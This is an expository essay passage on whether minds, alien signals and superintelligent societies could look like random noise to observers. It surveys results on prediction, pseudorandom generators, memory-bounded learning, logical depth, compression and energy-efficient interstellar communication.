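A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more, but Legg also proves that it does not need much more than n. His example predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and bases its predictions on those whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs never produce enough output to compare, so the predictor also stores the number of programs that print forever, and stops waiting once that many have produced enough. Storing this number takes little more than n bits.

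If the imaginary observer stored such a predictor in its billion bits and had unlimited time and scratch paper, it could eventually learn any sequence with a complexity of up to nearly a billion bits. Learning a sequence here means predicting it without mistakes after some point, though the observer might never know it had reached that point.

Some individual sequences are also hard for every simple predictor, but Legg shows that they take extraordinarily long to compute. One short program can learn to predict every sequence that some other program computes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the first n bits, once n is large enough. Even a mind that spent 10²⁴ steps on each bit would meet this condition from the 87th bit onwards. The same short program could therefore in principle learn to predict any physical mind running without outside input or chance, so Legg's hard sequences do not model such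 a mind's behaviour.

That short program is too slow to use in practice. After reading n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. At the hundredth bit, that is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. It also can't find a rule of a million bits before it has read a million bits of the record. For behaviour that a physical system could produce, the obstacle is therefore the time needed to find the rule, not the complexity of the predictor.

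Legg adds a limit on proof that resembles Chaitin's. Any consistent formal system able to express claims about such predictors has a complexity threshold. For any level above this threshold, the system can't prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that level. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. Mathematicians could know that extremely general predictors exist without being able to prove that a given machine is one, and Legg expects research on such predictors to become mainly experimental.

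### Looking for causes in coin flips

Some people have suspected that they were facing the opponent in Legg's proof. The computer scientist Brian Gaines's *On the Complexity of Causal Models* describes a box with two lamps and a key under each. The player had to press the key under the lamp that would light next, but one of the lamps lit at random, with equal probability, whichever key the player pressed.

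Gaines reports that none of his subjects recognised this, although some played for many hours. A mathematician concluded after half an hour that the box had two modes, one in which the lamp above the pressed key tended to light and one in which the opposite lamp did. He thought he had discovered something, although the two modes together cover every possible outcome. A behavioural scientist who was more than 20 correct guesses ahead said that he had a good strategy and would try some alternatives. His score fell below zero, and returning to his original strategy didn't help. He decided that the box was modelling his strategy and doing the opposite.

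These are anecdotes, and Gaines doesn't say how many people took part. His main contribution is to calculate what would happen to a perfectly rational observer who shared their assumption that every event has a cause. This observer always adopts the smallest deterministic finite-state machine that reproduces the whole record. If the source is a deterministic machine with M states, the observer's model never has more than M states, however long the record becomes.

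A model that reproduces a fair coin's flips keeps growing as the record gets longer. A deterministic machine without input passes through a chain of states and then enters a loop. If it has S states, there are 2^S ways to assign heads or tails to each state and S places where the loop can begin, so machines with up to S states can produce at most S × 2^S different records. For 15 states, that limit is 491,520. There are 1,048,576 possible records of 20 coin flips, so more than half of them need at least 16 states.

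Gaines proves that the expected number of states after N flips is more than N − log₂N − 2. For 1,000 flips, that is at least 988 states, almost as many as the flips themselves. The model fits every past flip but predicts the next one correctly only half the time. It also grows steadily when the source is less random. Even if one symbol appears only one time in fifty, the model in the long run has at least half as many states as there are observations.

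An observer who allows for chance can describe the box in a single sentence. Gaines concludes that insisting on perfect prediction leads to "essentially meaningless" models, which miss even the statistical regularities. Similarly, if an alien behaviour were partly random, an observer who insisted on explaining every symbol could think it far more complex than it is.

But a growing model doesn't prove that the source is random. Gaines gives the example of one A, one B, two As, two Bs, three As, three Bs and so on. His observer's model would grow without limit here too, because the sequence never settles into a loop. A person would see the rule almost immediately, but the rule requires a counter that can grow, which no finite-state model has.

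### Classes of automata

Yampolskiy uses differences of this kind to argue that people will not understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. He refers to the Chomsky hierarchy, the linguist Noam Chomsky's ranking of types of grammar. Each type corresponds to a class of machine, and a higher class can recognise sets of strings that a lower one can't. A machine recognises a set if it accepts every string in it and no others.

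A finite-state machine can't recognise the set of strings made up of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, because it has to remember how many As it has read, and there are more possible numbers than states. A pushdown automaton can, because it has an unlimited stack, to which it adds a symbol for each A and from which it removes one for each B. It can't recognise equal runs of As, Bs and Cs, because removing symbols to check the Bs leaves nothing to check the Cs against. A linear-bounded automaton, which can write on a tape as long as its input, can recognise these strings, and a Turing machine, whose tape is unlimited, can recognise still more sets.

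Yampolskiy contrasts a machine that holds a trillion items in short-term memory with a person who holds about seven. He argues that the machine's capacity would seem infinite to the person, though he doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have infinite memory. He therefore places the two in different classes in practice, while conceding that they belong to the same class in theory.

This concession weakens his argument more than he admits. The hierarchy distinguishes between limited and unlimited storage, and between different ways of using unlimited storage. Seven and a trillion are both limited. Without external storage, a human brain and any physical superintelligence are both finite-state machines. If both can use a tape that grows as needed, both can run any program. They belong to different classes only if the machine is given the tape and the person is not.

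The impossibility theorems about the hierarchy need strings of unlimited length, so they also don't start to apply just because one memory is much larger than another. A finite-state machine can recognise any finite set of strings, however large, if only by containing a list of them. A machine with 50 bits of memory for counting can compare runs of up to about 10¹⁵ As and Bs. Reading that many As at a million a second would take more than thirty years, so a trillion items of memory would be no advantage in this task.

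Other tasks need memory in proportion to the length of the input. A machine that reads a string only once has to store the whole first half to check with certainty that the second half is the first half backwards. A mind with a trillion items of memory could do this for strings too long for an unaided person to check. But the person can still know the rule, which fits in a sentence, as with the binary counter.

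Yampolskiy also cites Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala, who model what people can calculate in their heads as a much more restricted kind of computation. This is a fair description of someone working without notes, but not of someone with pencil and paper, who can use the same methods as a machine with a larger memory, only more slowly. Writing down a trillion items at one a second would take about 32,000 years.

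## Short rules whose output passes for noise

Champernowne's sequence looks like noise to an observer with a fixed memory only once the record is impossibly long. Until then, two counters are enough to detect its pattern. Computer scientists have since designed short rules whose output a limited observer can't tell from coin flips even in a record of realistic length. These rules are the strongest support for the idea that orderly behaviour could look like noise.

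### Randomness relative to an observer

Whether something looks like noise depends on the observer. *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (Blum and Micali, 1984) illustrates this with a bet on a coin already spinning in the air. The coin's motion determines the result, but a player with a pocket calculator should win only half the time, because the coin lands before the player can start calculating. A player with a computer that could photograph the coin and work out its motion might win 51 per cent of the time.

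A pseudorandom generator relies on limits of this kind. It is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, describes every such generator by the length of its output, the class of tests it must fool, and the time and memory it may use itself. Let D be a test that reads a string and answers 1 or 0, let G(s) be the generator's output from a random seed s, and let r be a run of coin flips of the same length. The generator fools D if

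|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]| < ε,

where Pr means "the probability that" and ε is a number too small to matter. In other words, the test gives each answer almost equally often whether it is reading generated bits or coin flips.

The output of a pseudorandom generator is far from random in Kolmogorov's sense. A generator that turns 256-bit seeds into million-bit strings can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and each has a short description, consisting of the seed and the generator's program. Checking whether any seed produces a given string would therefore distinguish generated strings from incompressible ones, which pass every test. The generator is useful only if the observer can't carry out this test or any other that would expose it.

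The guarantee also assumes that someone picks the seed at random after the observer has chosen a test. An observer who had memorised the first fifty bits of one output would recognise that output.

### Fooling a limited memory

For observers with limited memory, such generators exist without any unproved assumption. Nisan (1992), in *Pseudorandom Generators for Space-Bounded Computation*, constructed one that stretches a seed of length proportional to S × log R into R bits. No observer that reads the output once with S bits of memory can tell it from coin flips. Nisan models the observer as a finite-state machine. He designed the generator for programs that need many coin flips but little memory, which work just as well with the generated bits.

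The seed consists of a random block of bits and several randomly chosen hash functions, which are simple rules for turning one block into another. Using small numbers in place of blocks, suppose the first function multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder after division by 17. The second multiplies by 3, adds 7 and also takes the remainder after division by 17.

1. Start with the block 4.
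2. Apply the first function to get 6, so the output is now 4, 6.
3. Apply the second function to the starting block to get 2, then apply the first function to that to get 13. The output is now 4, 6, 2, 13.

A third function would give a new starting block, from which the same steps would produce four more blocks. Each additional function doubles the number of blocks, so twenty functions yield more than a million.

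The observer misses the connection between blocks because the real blocks are much longer than its memory. After reading one, it knows only that the block was one of those that lead to its current state. Nisan proves that for almost every hash function, this knowledge is practically useless for predicting the next block. If A is the set of blocks leading to the current state and B is any set of possible next blocks, the chance of a block from A followed by one from B is almost exactly what it would be if the blocks were independent. Each doubling adds a small error, but the total stays negligible.

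For the imaginary observer with a billion bits of memory, the constants in Nisan's proof give blocks of 20 billion bits. Sixteen hash functions expand a seed of roughly 10¹² bits into 65,536 blocks, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bits. Like the repeating block, this record has a full description that is longer than the observer's memory but shorter than the record itself. An observer could detect the repeating block with fewer than 300 bits of memory, but a billion bits are not enough to detect anything in Nisan's record. The argument from memory is right about records like this one, whose full description is too long to hold and whose behaviour looks like noise.

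Goldreich points out that a generator can fool only observers whose memory is no larger than its seed. An observer with slightly more memory could store the start of the output, up to twenty bits more than the seed's length, and check whether any seed produces it. Fewer than one in a million random strings would pass this test, so a match would be almost conclusive, although the search might take extremely long. A mind with a few trillion bits of memory could therefore detect a pattern in output that looks like noise to an observer with less.

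Nisan's theorem also does not cover an observer who can reread the record. Goldreich notes that proving a similar result for observers who can move back and forth would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. The theorem applies to someone listening to a live signal without taking notes. People who study a recording can go back to any part of it, which amounts to having a large external memory.

### Fooling a limited amount of time

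Nisan's seed has to be longer than the observer's memory. If the observer has limited time instead, a seed of a few hundred bits may be enough.

Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub described a simple generator in *A simple unpredictable pseudo random number generator* (1986). It multiplies two secret primes to get N, then repeatedly squares a number and replaces it with the remainder after division by N. The output is the last binary digit of each remainder. With the primes 11 and 19, N is 209. Starting from 3, the remainders are 9, 81, 82, 36, 42 and 92, which give the bits 110000. This example repeats after twelve steps, but with primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the output from coin flips.

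As Aaronson explains, computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Blum and Micali call a generator strong if no efficient observer who has seen the output so far can predict the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. They built one from the discrete logarithm problem. In this problem, a known number is raised to an unknown exponent and the result is divided by a known prime, and the task is to find the exponent from the remainder. They proved that anyone who could efficiently predict the generator's next bit could also solve this problem efficiently.

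Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that if no efficient observer can predict the next bit of an output, no efficient test of any sort can distinguish that output from coin flips. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger requirement than it might seem, since it also rules out efficient observers noticing something odd about the output that doesn't help them predict it.

Suppose a test classifies 60 per cent of coin-flip strings as random, but only 50 per cent of a generator's million-bit outputs. An observer starts with a million coin flips and replaces them with the generator's bits, one at a time from the left. The chance that the test classifies the string as random falls by ten percentage points over the million replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by one in ten million or more. The observer can use the test to predict the generator's bit at that position from the earlier ones. They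 guess the bit at random, fill in the rest of the string with coin flips and run the test. If the test classifies the string as generated, they keep the guess, and otherwise they switch it. Their prediction will be right at least 50.00001 per cent of the time.

These observers can therefore detect a pattern if and only if they can predict some part of it slightly better than chance. But the prediction may be right only 50.00001 per cent of the time, at a single position, and it does not explain the pattern.

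Unlike Nisan's theorem, these results assume that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because it is quick to do but no one knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product. Goldreich presents the general theorem that pseudorandom generators of this type exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though Aaronson notes that modern cryptography relies on the belief that at least some of the candidates work.

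A proof would also settle P versus NP, the famous open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proposed seed is easy to check by running the generator and comparing its output with the observed sequence. If all such problems were easy to solve, observers could find the seed efficiently and no generator of this type would be safe.

If the assumption holds, an observer needs either the seed or an enormous amount of time. Someone who has the seed, which fits on a slip of paper, can predict every bit. Without it, a computer that tested a trillion 256-bit seeds a second would need about 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. Adding twenty bits to the seed would cancel out a millionfold increase in speed, so a long enough seed makes the output look like noise to superhuman observers as well as to us.

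Egan's student of the aliens, with unlimited time and paper, could still find the seed by trying every possibility. A more capable mind might know an efficient way to reverse functions that we believe to be one-way. Its advantage would then be a mathematical idea, which it could perhaps teach us, rather than greater memory or speed.

### Rules that are easier to remember than to learn

An observer may have enough memory to hold a rule but not enough to discover it from examples. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved this for parity learning, in which the learner has to work out a secret string of n bits. Each example consists of a random n-bit string and an answer, which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise.

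With three bits this is easy to do by hand. Call the secret's bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and suppose the learner sees these examples:

| Random string | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ is odd |
| 011 | 1 | x₂ + x₃ is odd |
| 111 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even |

Since x₁ + x₂ is odd and adding x₃ makes the total even, x₃ must be 1. The second example then requires x₂ to be 0, and the first requires x₁ to be 1. The secret is 101.

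This method is Gaussian elimination, the ordinary way to solve simultaneous equations. For a secret of n bits, n + 10 examples suffice more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but the learner has to store about n equations of about n bits each. A learner with little more than n bits of memory can instead test possible secrets one by one, moving on whenever a new example contradicts the current guess. This needs exponentially many examples, since there are 2ⁿ possible secrets.

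Raz proved that no method can avoid this choice. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. The central part of the proof is about learners that remember equations about the secret. Reaching any particular memory state that narrows the secret down substantially would take a long series of lucky examples, so the chance of reaching it is around 2^(−cn²) for some positive constant c. A memory much smaller than n² bits has too few states for these chances to add up to a noticeable probability. Raz then shows that other ways of using the memory can't do much better.

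If the secret has 1,000 bits, a learner with 40,000 bits of memory could store it forty times over. Yet the theorem's limit still applies to this learner, whereas a learner with about a million bits could find the secret from roughly a thousand examples. The theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the exact number of examples the first learner would need. Until it has seen that many, it can't predict the answers noticeably better than chance, even when it sees each random string before guessing.

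The notebook reply works well here. A million zeros and ones would fill about 330 pages at 3,000 to a page, and a person processing one bit a second without a break could finish the elimination in about five years. Raz's limit applies because a learner who hasn't stored an example can't go back to it. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2023) proves that a learner who reads the same examples twice, with memory well below n to the power 1.5, still needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the square root of n.

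*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) notes that the limit also applies to learning the rule only approximately, and that later work extended it to secrets consisting mostly of zeros.

### Short programs that take very long to run

Having the rule may not be enough either, because a short program, like the 400-bit one in Yudkowsky's example, can take an extremely long time to produce its output. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of this running time.

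Roughly, a string is deep if its shortest program takes many steps to run. Since a slightly longer program might be much faster, Bennett gives a more careful definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be shortened by at least s bits. Bennett treats these extra bits as unsupported assumptions. If s is 50, any quicker explanation of the string requires a coincidence about as unlikely as 50 heads in a row.

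A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them almost at once. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the shortest program just contains a copy of them and prints it. Bennett takes his examples of deep objects from nature, where even one DNA molecule contains evidence of a long evolutionary history. Without that history, we would have to treat the molecule's organisation as an accident.

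Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process is very unlikely to. He calls this the "slow growth law" and illustrates it with a flask of sterile nutrient. A single bacterium added to the flask can quickly fill it with bacteria, but the depth was already present in the first one. Without that bacterium, the flask won't quickly produce one.

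The output of a pseudorandom generator need not be deep, because the generator can produce it quickly from the seed. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if it is hard to find from it a program close to the shortest. With a cryptic behaviour, an observer mainly struggles to find the rule from the record, whereas with a deep one the observer may have the rule but be unable to carry it out in time. If a behaviour took 10³⁰ steps to generate and had no shortcut, a person doing one step a second would need about 3 × 10²² years.

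A deep behaviour doesn't have to look like noise, though. Living things, Bennett's main example of depth, are full of obvious regularities. An observer may be able to predict much of what an animal does without simulating the evolution that produced it.

### Whether a mind would behave like this

A good generator run with a randomly chosen seed will almost certainly produce output that looks like noise to the intended observers, because a one-way function must by definition be hard to reverse for typical inputs, not just a few. One could object that computer scientists designed these generators to fool observers, and that no animal or alien needs to behave like one. The definition doesn't establish how often a rule that arose for some other reason would happen to be a good generator.

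Experience with ordinary random-number programs suggests that it would be rare. For decades programmers used a rule that multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. The numbers look well mixed when the constants are chosen well, but Blum and Micali report that Joan Plumstead found a way to infer the sequence even when all three constants are unknown.

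The mixing gives little protection. In a small example, an observer can work out the whole rule from six numbers, 4, 6, 16, 15, 10 and 2. The differences between neighbouring numbers are 2, 10, −1, −5 and −8. For each run of three differences, the observer multiplies the outer two and subtracts the square of the middle one, which gives −102, −51 and −17. For any rule of this type, these results are multiples of the divisor. The largest number that divides all three is 17, so the divisor is 17. The first two differences then show that the multiplier is 5, because 5 × 2 = 10, and the first two numbers show that the added constant is 3.

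Putting a hard problem into the rule isn't enough to make its output look random either. Blum and Micali note that sequences can be well mixed and contain hard problems but still imitate randomness poorly. Goldreich notes that a sequence that passes some statistical tests may still fail the next one. A record that looks random today may therefore have a simple pattern that nobody has tested for.

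The behaviour of a mind that acts in the world is even less likely to look like noise by accident. One lasting regularity, such as an animal's regular hours of sleep or a ship's continuous path, would be enough to distinguish it from noise. There is more reason to expect depth than pseudorandomness, since any evolved mind has a long history. Bennett argues that some physical processes produce deep objects efficiently, if strong pseudorandom functions exist.

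Deliberate encryption is a much better reason to expect noise. People already use pseudorandom bits to disguise messages, flipping a bit of the message wherever the generator produces a 1. A recipient with the same seed can flip the bits back, but the result looks random to everyone else. Raz's theorem also gives an encryption scheme, in which the secret string is the key and the answers disguise the message. It is secure, without any unproved assumption, against eavesdroppers with less than n²/25 bits of memory until the users have encrypted exponentially many bits. Efficient coding can also make messages look random, even when nobody wants to hide them.

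Encryption can conceal a computation as well as a message. Aaronson mentions fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009 and which lets someone compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result looks like gibberish to the person who did the computing, but anyone with the key can read it. If an alien encrypted its thinking this way, a person with its program and a large notebook could carry out every step correctly and still have no idea what the alien was thinking about, although its visible actions would be harder to disguise.

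## Why efficient signals and advanced societies may look random from outside

Regularities make a message longer than it needs to be, so even a sender with nothing to hide can save time, storage or energy by removing them. Several authors conclude that an advanced civilisation's signals, or even the civilisation itself, could look like noise to us.

### Removing redundancy from a message

Suppose half of the symbols in a language's texts are As, a quarter are Bs, and an eighth each are Cs and Ds. The plainest binary code uses two bits for every symbol. A more efficient code uses fewer bits for common symbols and more for rare ones:

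| Symbol | Share of text | Two-bit code | Efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The text ABACADAB contains the symbols in exactly these proportions. The two-bit code turns it into 0001001000110001, which has sixteen bits, five of them 1s. The efficient code turns it into 01001100111010, which has fourteen bits, seven of them 1s. The efficient code needs no spaces between symbols, because no codeword is the beginning of another.

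The efficient code produces equal shares of 0s and 1s because every bit is as unpredictable as a coin flip, provided each symbol is independent of the ones before it. The next symbol is an A half the time, so its codeword starts with 0 half the time. When the codeword starts with 1, the symbol is a B half the time, so the second bit is also evenly split, and the same is true of the third bit of C and D. A stranger could detect the two-bit version by counting its 1s, but no test could distinguish the efficient version from coin flips.

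Real languages have more regularities than this. In English, for example, u nearly always follows q, and a code based only on the frequency of single letters leaves that pattern in its output. To remove every pattern, a sender would have to find the shortest program for the message, and no general procedure can do this. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016) infer in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* that compressed messages from aliens could still contain detectable patterns.

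Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan discuss the Lempel-Ziv-Welch algorithm, a common compression method that doesn't require the symbol frequencies in advance. It cuts a text into the shortest pieces that haven't occurred before, so ABABABA becomes A, B, AB and ABA. Each piece longer than one symbol is an earlier piece plus one more symbol, so the sender can transmit the earlier piece's number and the extra symbol. Because these numbers refer only to earlier pieces, they start small and tend to grow, which a stranger might notice. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan also suggest several statistical tests, but they demonstrate only one, on artificial mixtures of regular and random numbers, and don't show that it works on well-compressed messages.

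Compression also makes a message fragile. If interference changes the first bit of the efficient version above from 0 to 1, the text decodes as CACADAB. A sender using a noisy channel must therefore put some redundancy back. In *Design for minimum energy in starship and interstellar communication*, the communications engineer David Messerschmitt (2014) points out that a civilisation can't know when anyone will be listening, so it would have to send the same message repeatedly. A receiver could then combine the copies to correct errors. If one bit in a thousand is wrong in each copy, combining five copies leaves about one error in 100 million bits.

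Repetition of this kind is easy to detect. At those error rates, a 100-bit snippet from one copy would match the next copy exactly about four times in five, so the snippet method for finding a repeating block would work here too.

### Light that carries as much information as possible

In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended the argument from strings of symbols to light and radio waves. Their paper, a 1999 preprint published in a journal in 2004, is subtitled "Why any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from noise". They assume that the sender has a fixed average energy per message and wants to convey as much information as possible.

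The information theorist Claude Shannon measured the average information in a message by S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of sending message i. If all messages take the same energy to send, S is greatest when they are equally likely. If some take more energy than others, the sender should use those less often, reducing their frequency by the same factor for each extra unit of energy.

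Suppose three messages take 0, 1 and 2 units of energy to send, and the sender can use an average of 4/7 of a unit per message. Sending them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the time conveys 1.38 bits per message. Sending only the first two, with the same average energy use, conveys 0.99 bits.

Heat follows the same rule. The formula for S is also the formula for thermodynamic entropy, which reaches its maximum when a system settles at a steady temperature. Lachmann and colleagues apply this to light with a thought experiment:

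1. A sender has a tube with perfectly reflecting walls and can set up any pattern of light inside it. Each pattern stands for one message.
2. To convey the most information for a given average energy, the sender must choose patterns with the probabilities that heat would give them. A state in which each photon has energy E then contains 1/(e^(E/T) − 1) photons on average, where T is a temperature measured in units of energy.
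3. The sender opens one end of the tube and the light travels to a receiver. Counting the states whose photons will hit the receiver gives an intensity proportional to E³/(e^(E/T) − 1).

This is the black-body spectrum, the mixture of wavelengths given off by a hot, perfectly black object. A larger energy budget only raises the apparent temperature. If another beam from the same tube could carry more information, running that beam backwards in time would trap it in the tube and produce a set of patterns better than the best possible set, which is a contradiction. For a one-watt signal between a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, placed one metre apart, the limit is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second.

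Someone who doesn't know the code would therefore see only a warm glow. Looking for patterns in it wouldn't help, because any pattern would mean the sender had wasted energy.

The paper gives an upper limit but no method of reaching it. To reach it, the receiver would also have to measure where on its surface each photon arrives, or from which direction, and most receivers can't. If they can measure only timing, energy and polarisation, the best spectrum is proportional to E/(e^(E/T) − 1), and the one-watt limit falls to 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second. Lachmann and colleagues note that this spectrum is easy to distinguish from an ordinary black body's. It is also the best spectrum for a broadcast to receivers in unknown places, the kind of signal that strangers are most likely to pick up.

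Even a perfect black-body spectrum would attract attention. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (Hippke and Forgan, 2017) cites a survey of 789,593 stars in which only 17 matched a black body to within about one per cent. Elements in a star's atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths, which leaves dark lines in its spectrum. Hippke and Forgan argue that a perfect black-body spectrum would be extraordinary evidence of an artificial source, unless it came from a black hole or a very young star.

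They add that a practical sender would avoid wavelengths that interstellar gas absorbs, so its spectrum would have sharp gaps where natural ones fade smoothly. The sender would also gain little from using the whole spectrum. Unless the receiver collects more than about 10¹⁰ photons a second, a laser at nearly a single wavelength conveys almost as many bits per photon.

A tight beam can escape notice for a simpler reason: an observer outside it receives nothing. Instruments can also miss signals that reach them. Hippke and Forgan calculate that one optical search, which looked for groups of at least 100 photons per square metre within five nanoseconds, could miss a stream carrying more than a billion bits a second.

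A sender who wants to be found has no reason to aim for the limit that Lachmann and colleagues derive. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2021) treats the search for aliens as a yes-or-no question and notes that a signal meant to attract attention may need only a few bits. According to *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), the usual proposals concentrate a signal in a very short time or a very narrow range of frequencies. A natural source can't flash faster than light can cross it, and the motion of atoms in a gas spreads out the frequencies of the light they emit. An extremely brief or narrow-band signal would therefore have to be artificial.

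### Efficient signals that stand out

Senders who care about efficiency may not produce anything like a warm glow either. Messerschmitt (2013), in *End-to-end interstellar communication system design for power efficiency*, starts from a different problem, which is to make a radio signal readable above the background noise of space with as little energy as possible. If a signal with information rate R and power P occupies a bandwidth B, and the noise has power N per unit of bandwidth, reliable communication requires

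R < B log₂(1 + P/(NB)).

Increasing the bandwidth B raises the right-hand side, so a signal that uses a wider band needs less power. At a frequency of 5 gigahertz, the minimum energy is about eight photons per bit at the receiver, however advanced the technology. A narrowband signal needs ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more energy.

Messerschmitt's later paper describes a simple code that can approach this limit. The sender divides a period of time into 8 slots and the band into 256 frequencies, which makes a grid of 2,048 positions. It then transmits a single burst of energy in one of them. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, the position of the burst conveys 11 bits. Doubling the size of the grid adds another bit for little extra energy.

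If the message is well compressed, the bursts jump around the grid at random, and a stranger cannot read it. But each burst has to rise clearly above the background noise for the intended receiver to detect it, so the stranger can also detect each burst without knowing the code.

An observer who guessed the grid's layout would also notice that every grid contained exactly one burst. If natural bursts fell into the places independently at the same average rate, only about 37 per cent of grids would contain exactly one, and the probability of a hundred such grids in a row would be about 1 in 10⁴³.

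Messerschmitt says existing searches would miss these signals because they look for a continuous tone and dismiss isolated bursts as "false alarms". He recommends recording every burst in a shared database and searching again where they occur. Crilly's *An interstellar communication method* (2021) describes a similar search, which uses synchronised radio telescopes to look for energy-efficient signals with elements distinct from random noise.

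This work shows that an efficient signal can be conspicuous, but not that it must be. A more complicated code could spread each bit's energy thinly across the whole band, so that a stranger would detect only slightly stronger noise. Messerschmitt prefers bursts partly because they are simple, and two civilisations that can't consult each other are more likely to arrive at the same design if it is simple. A network whose members already share a code wouldn't need to keep it simple for strangers.

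### A society too fast to follow

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter applies the compression argument to a whole society. He imagines intelligent programs living in a virtual world and turning a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. Biological humans watching from outside can at first record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall increasingly far behind. If the society ran a million times faster than ours, humans would need eleven and a half days to watch one second of its activity at their own pace.

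Eventually the outside observers' recording equipment can't keep up with the programs, and the observers can measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. Hutter doubts that they would still connect these with intelligence. The programs could slow down and talk to the observers, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information.

Speed alone needn't make a society incomprehensible. Hutter accepts that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, outsiders could understand events by replaying them slowly, for as long as their equipment could record them. This resembles Aaronson's view, although Hutter thinks humans are unlikely to be so close to the limit.

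He supports his pessimism with an argument about compression. A virtual society consists of information, its members have strong reasons to compress that information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He concludes that "maybe" the society will look more and more like noise as its intelligence increases.

However, compressing what a society stores does not make its activity random. Outsiders with a full record of the computer's memory at every step could compare consecutive snapshots and see that most bits stayed the same, because each step would change only a small part of the memory. If the computer also ran without outside input or chance, its starting contents and rules would describe the entire record, as with Yudkowsky's simulated universe.

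Outsiders who could take only occasional snapshots of the society might find no connection between one snapshot and the next, so the society could look like noise to them. But this would be due as much to their slow equipment as to the society's compression.

### Compressed signals and compressed reasons

In *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett suggests that we may have failed to notice aliens because their signals are so well compressed that we mistake them for noise. (He is not the Charles Bennett who proposed logical depth.) He argues that a superintelligent AI's reasons would also be hard to follow. More compressed models of the world tend to predict better, much as a straight line through some data points usually predicts new points better than an elaborate curve. A highly intelligent system would therefore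 use highly compressed models, and its reasons "may be uninterpretable for the same reason a highly compressed signal is".

The comparison with signals doesn't support this conclusion. A compressed signal is hard for a stranger to read because they lack the decoder. A compressed model is a short rule, and short rules in a familiar language are often easier to understand than long ones. The straight line in Bennett's example is simpler than the curves it replaces. A short rule can still be hard to find or slow to apply, but compression doesn't cause those difficulties.

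Another of Bennett's arguments depends less on compression. In his account, people work out what someone means by asking which goal would explain their behaviour, and they assume that the other person's needs and experiences resemble their own. A non-human mind with different needs might care about things we ignore. Its behaviour could then seem mindless to us, or we might not notice it at all. This is a plausible obstacle to explanation, and more memory wouldn't remove it. Yet Bennett concedes that an observer could still measure the information in such signals and look for correlations, so they would not be noise just because they seemed strange to us.

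He infers that the more intelligent party has to do the explaining, in terms the other can follow. An AI with a human-like body, needs and surroundings might think enough like us to do this. He suggests that designers might have to impair the AI's thinking to guarantee it.

### From messages to acts

These arguments all concern messages or stored information, which are only part of a society's behaviour. Compression removes repetition from a message, but the repetition returns when someone acts on the message. The compressed design file for a gear may look random, but the gear cut from it has forty identical teeth, and anyone who found the gear could see that regularity without the file.

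A purposeful act usually brings about one of a few desired results out of a great many possible ones. If a fleet's radio messages are indistinguishable from noise but its ships keep arriving at the same port, an observer can detect the pattern in their routes and predict the next ship's destination. Compressing the messages further would not hide this pattern, because the ships still have to reach the port.

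Hutter expects the members of a virtual society to compete for computing resources, since those who want more will tend to displace those who don't. He also considers a society that expands outwards, turning the surrounding matter into computers. Outsiders would soon be competing with it for resources, and might have to flee. Even if they understood nothing of what the computers were doing, they could tell the expansion from noise and predict that it would continue.

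Bennett mentions the possibility that a non-human intelligence would destroy humanity for reasons we could not understand. Even so, the destruction itself would not look random.

*Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) lists industrial air pollution and very large structures in space among the signs of advanced societies that good enough telescopes could detect without receiving a message. A society that kept to a fixed amount of matter and never dealt with outsiders would be much harder to recognise, because outsiders might see little except its waste heat.

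Some agents have good reasons to act unpredictably. A football player taking penalties should vary the direction of the shots so that the goalkeeper can't anticipate them. A perfect player's choices between left and right might pass every test for randomness, even though the player always kicks the ball towards the goal.

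## How much of a behaviour must be described for it to be understood

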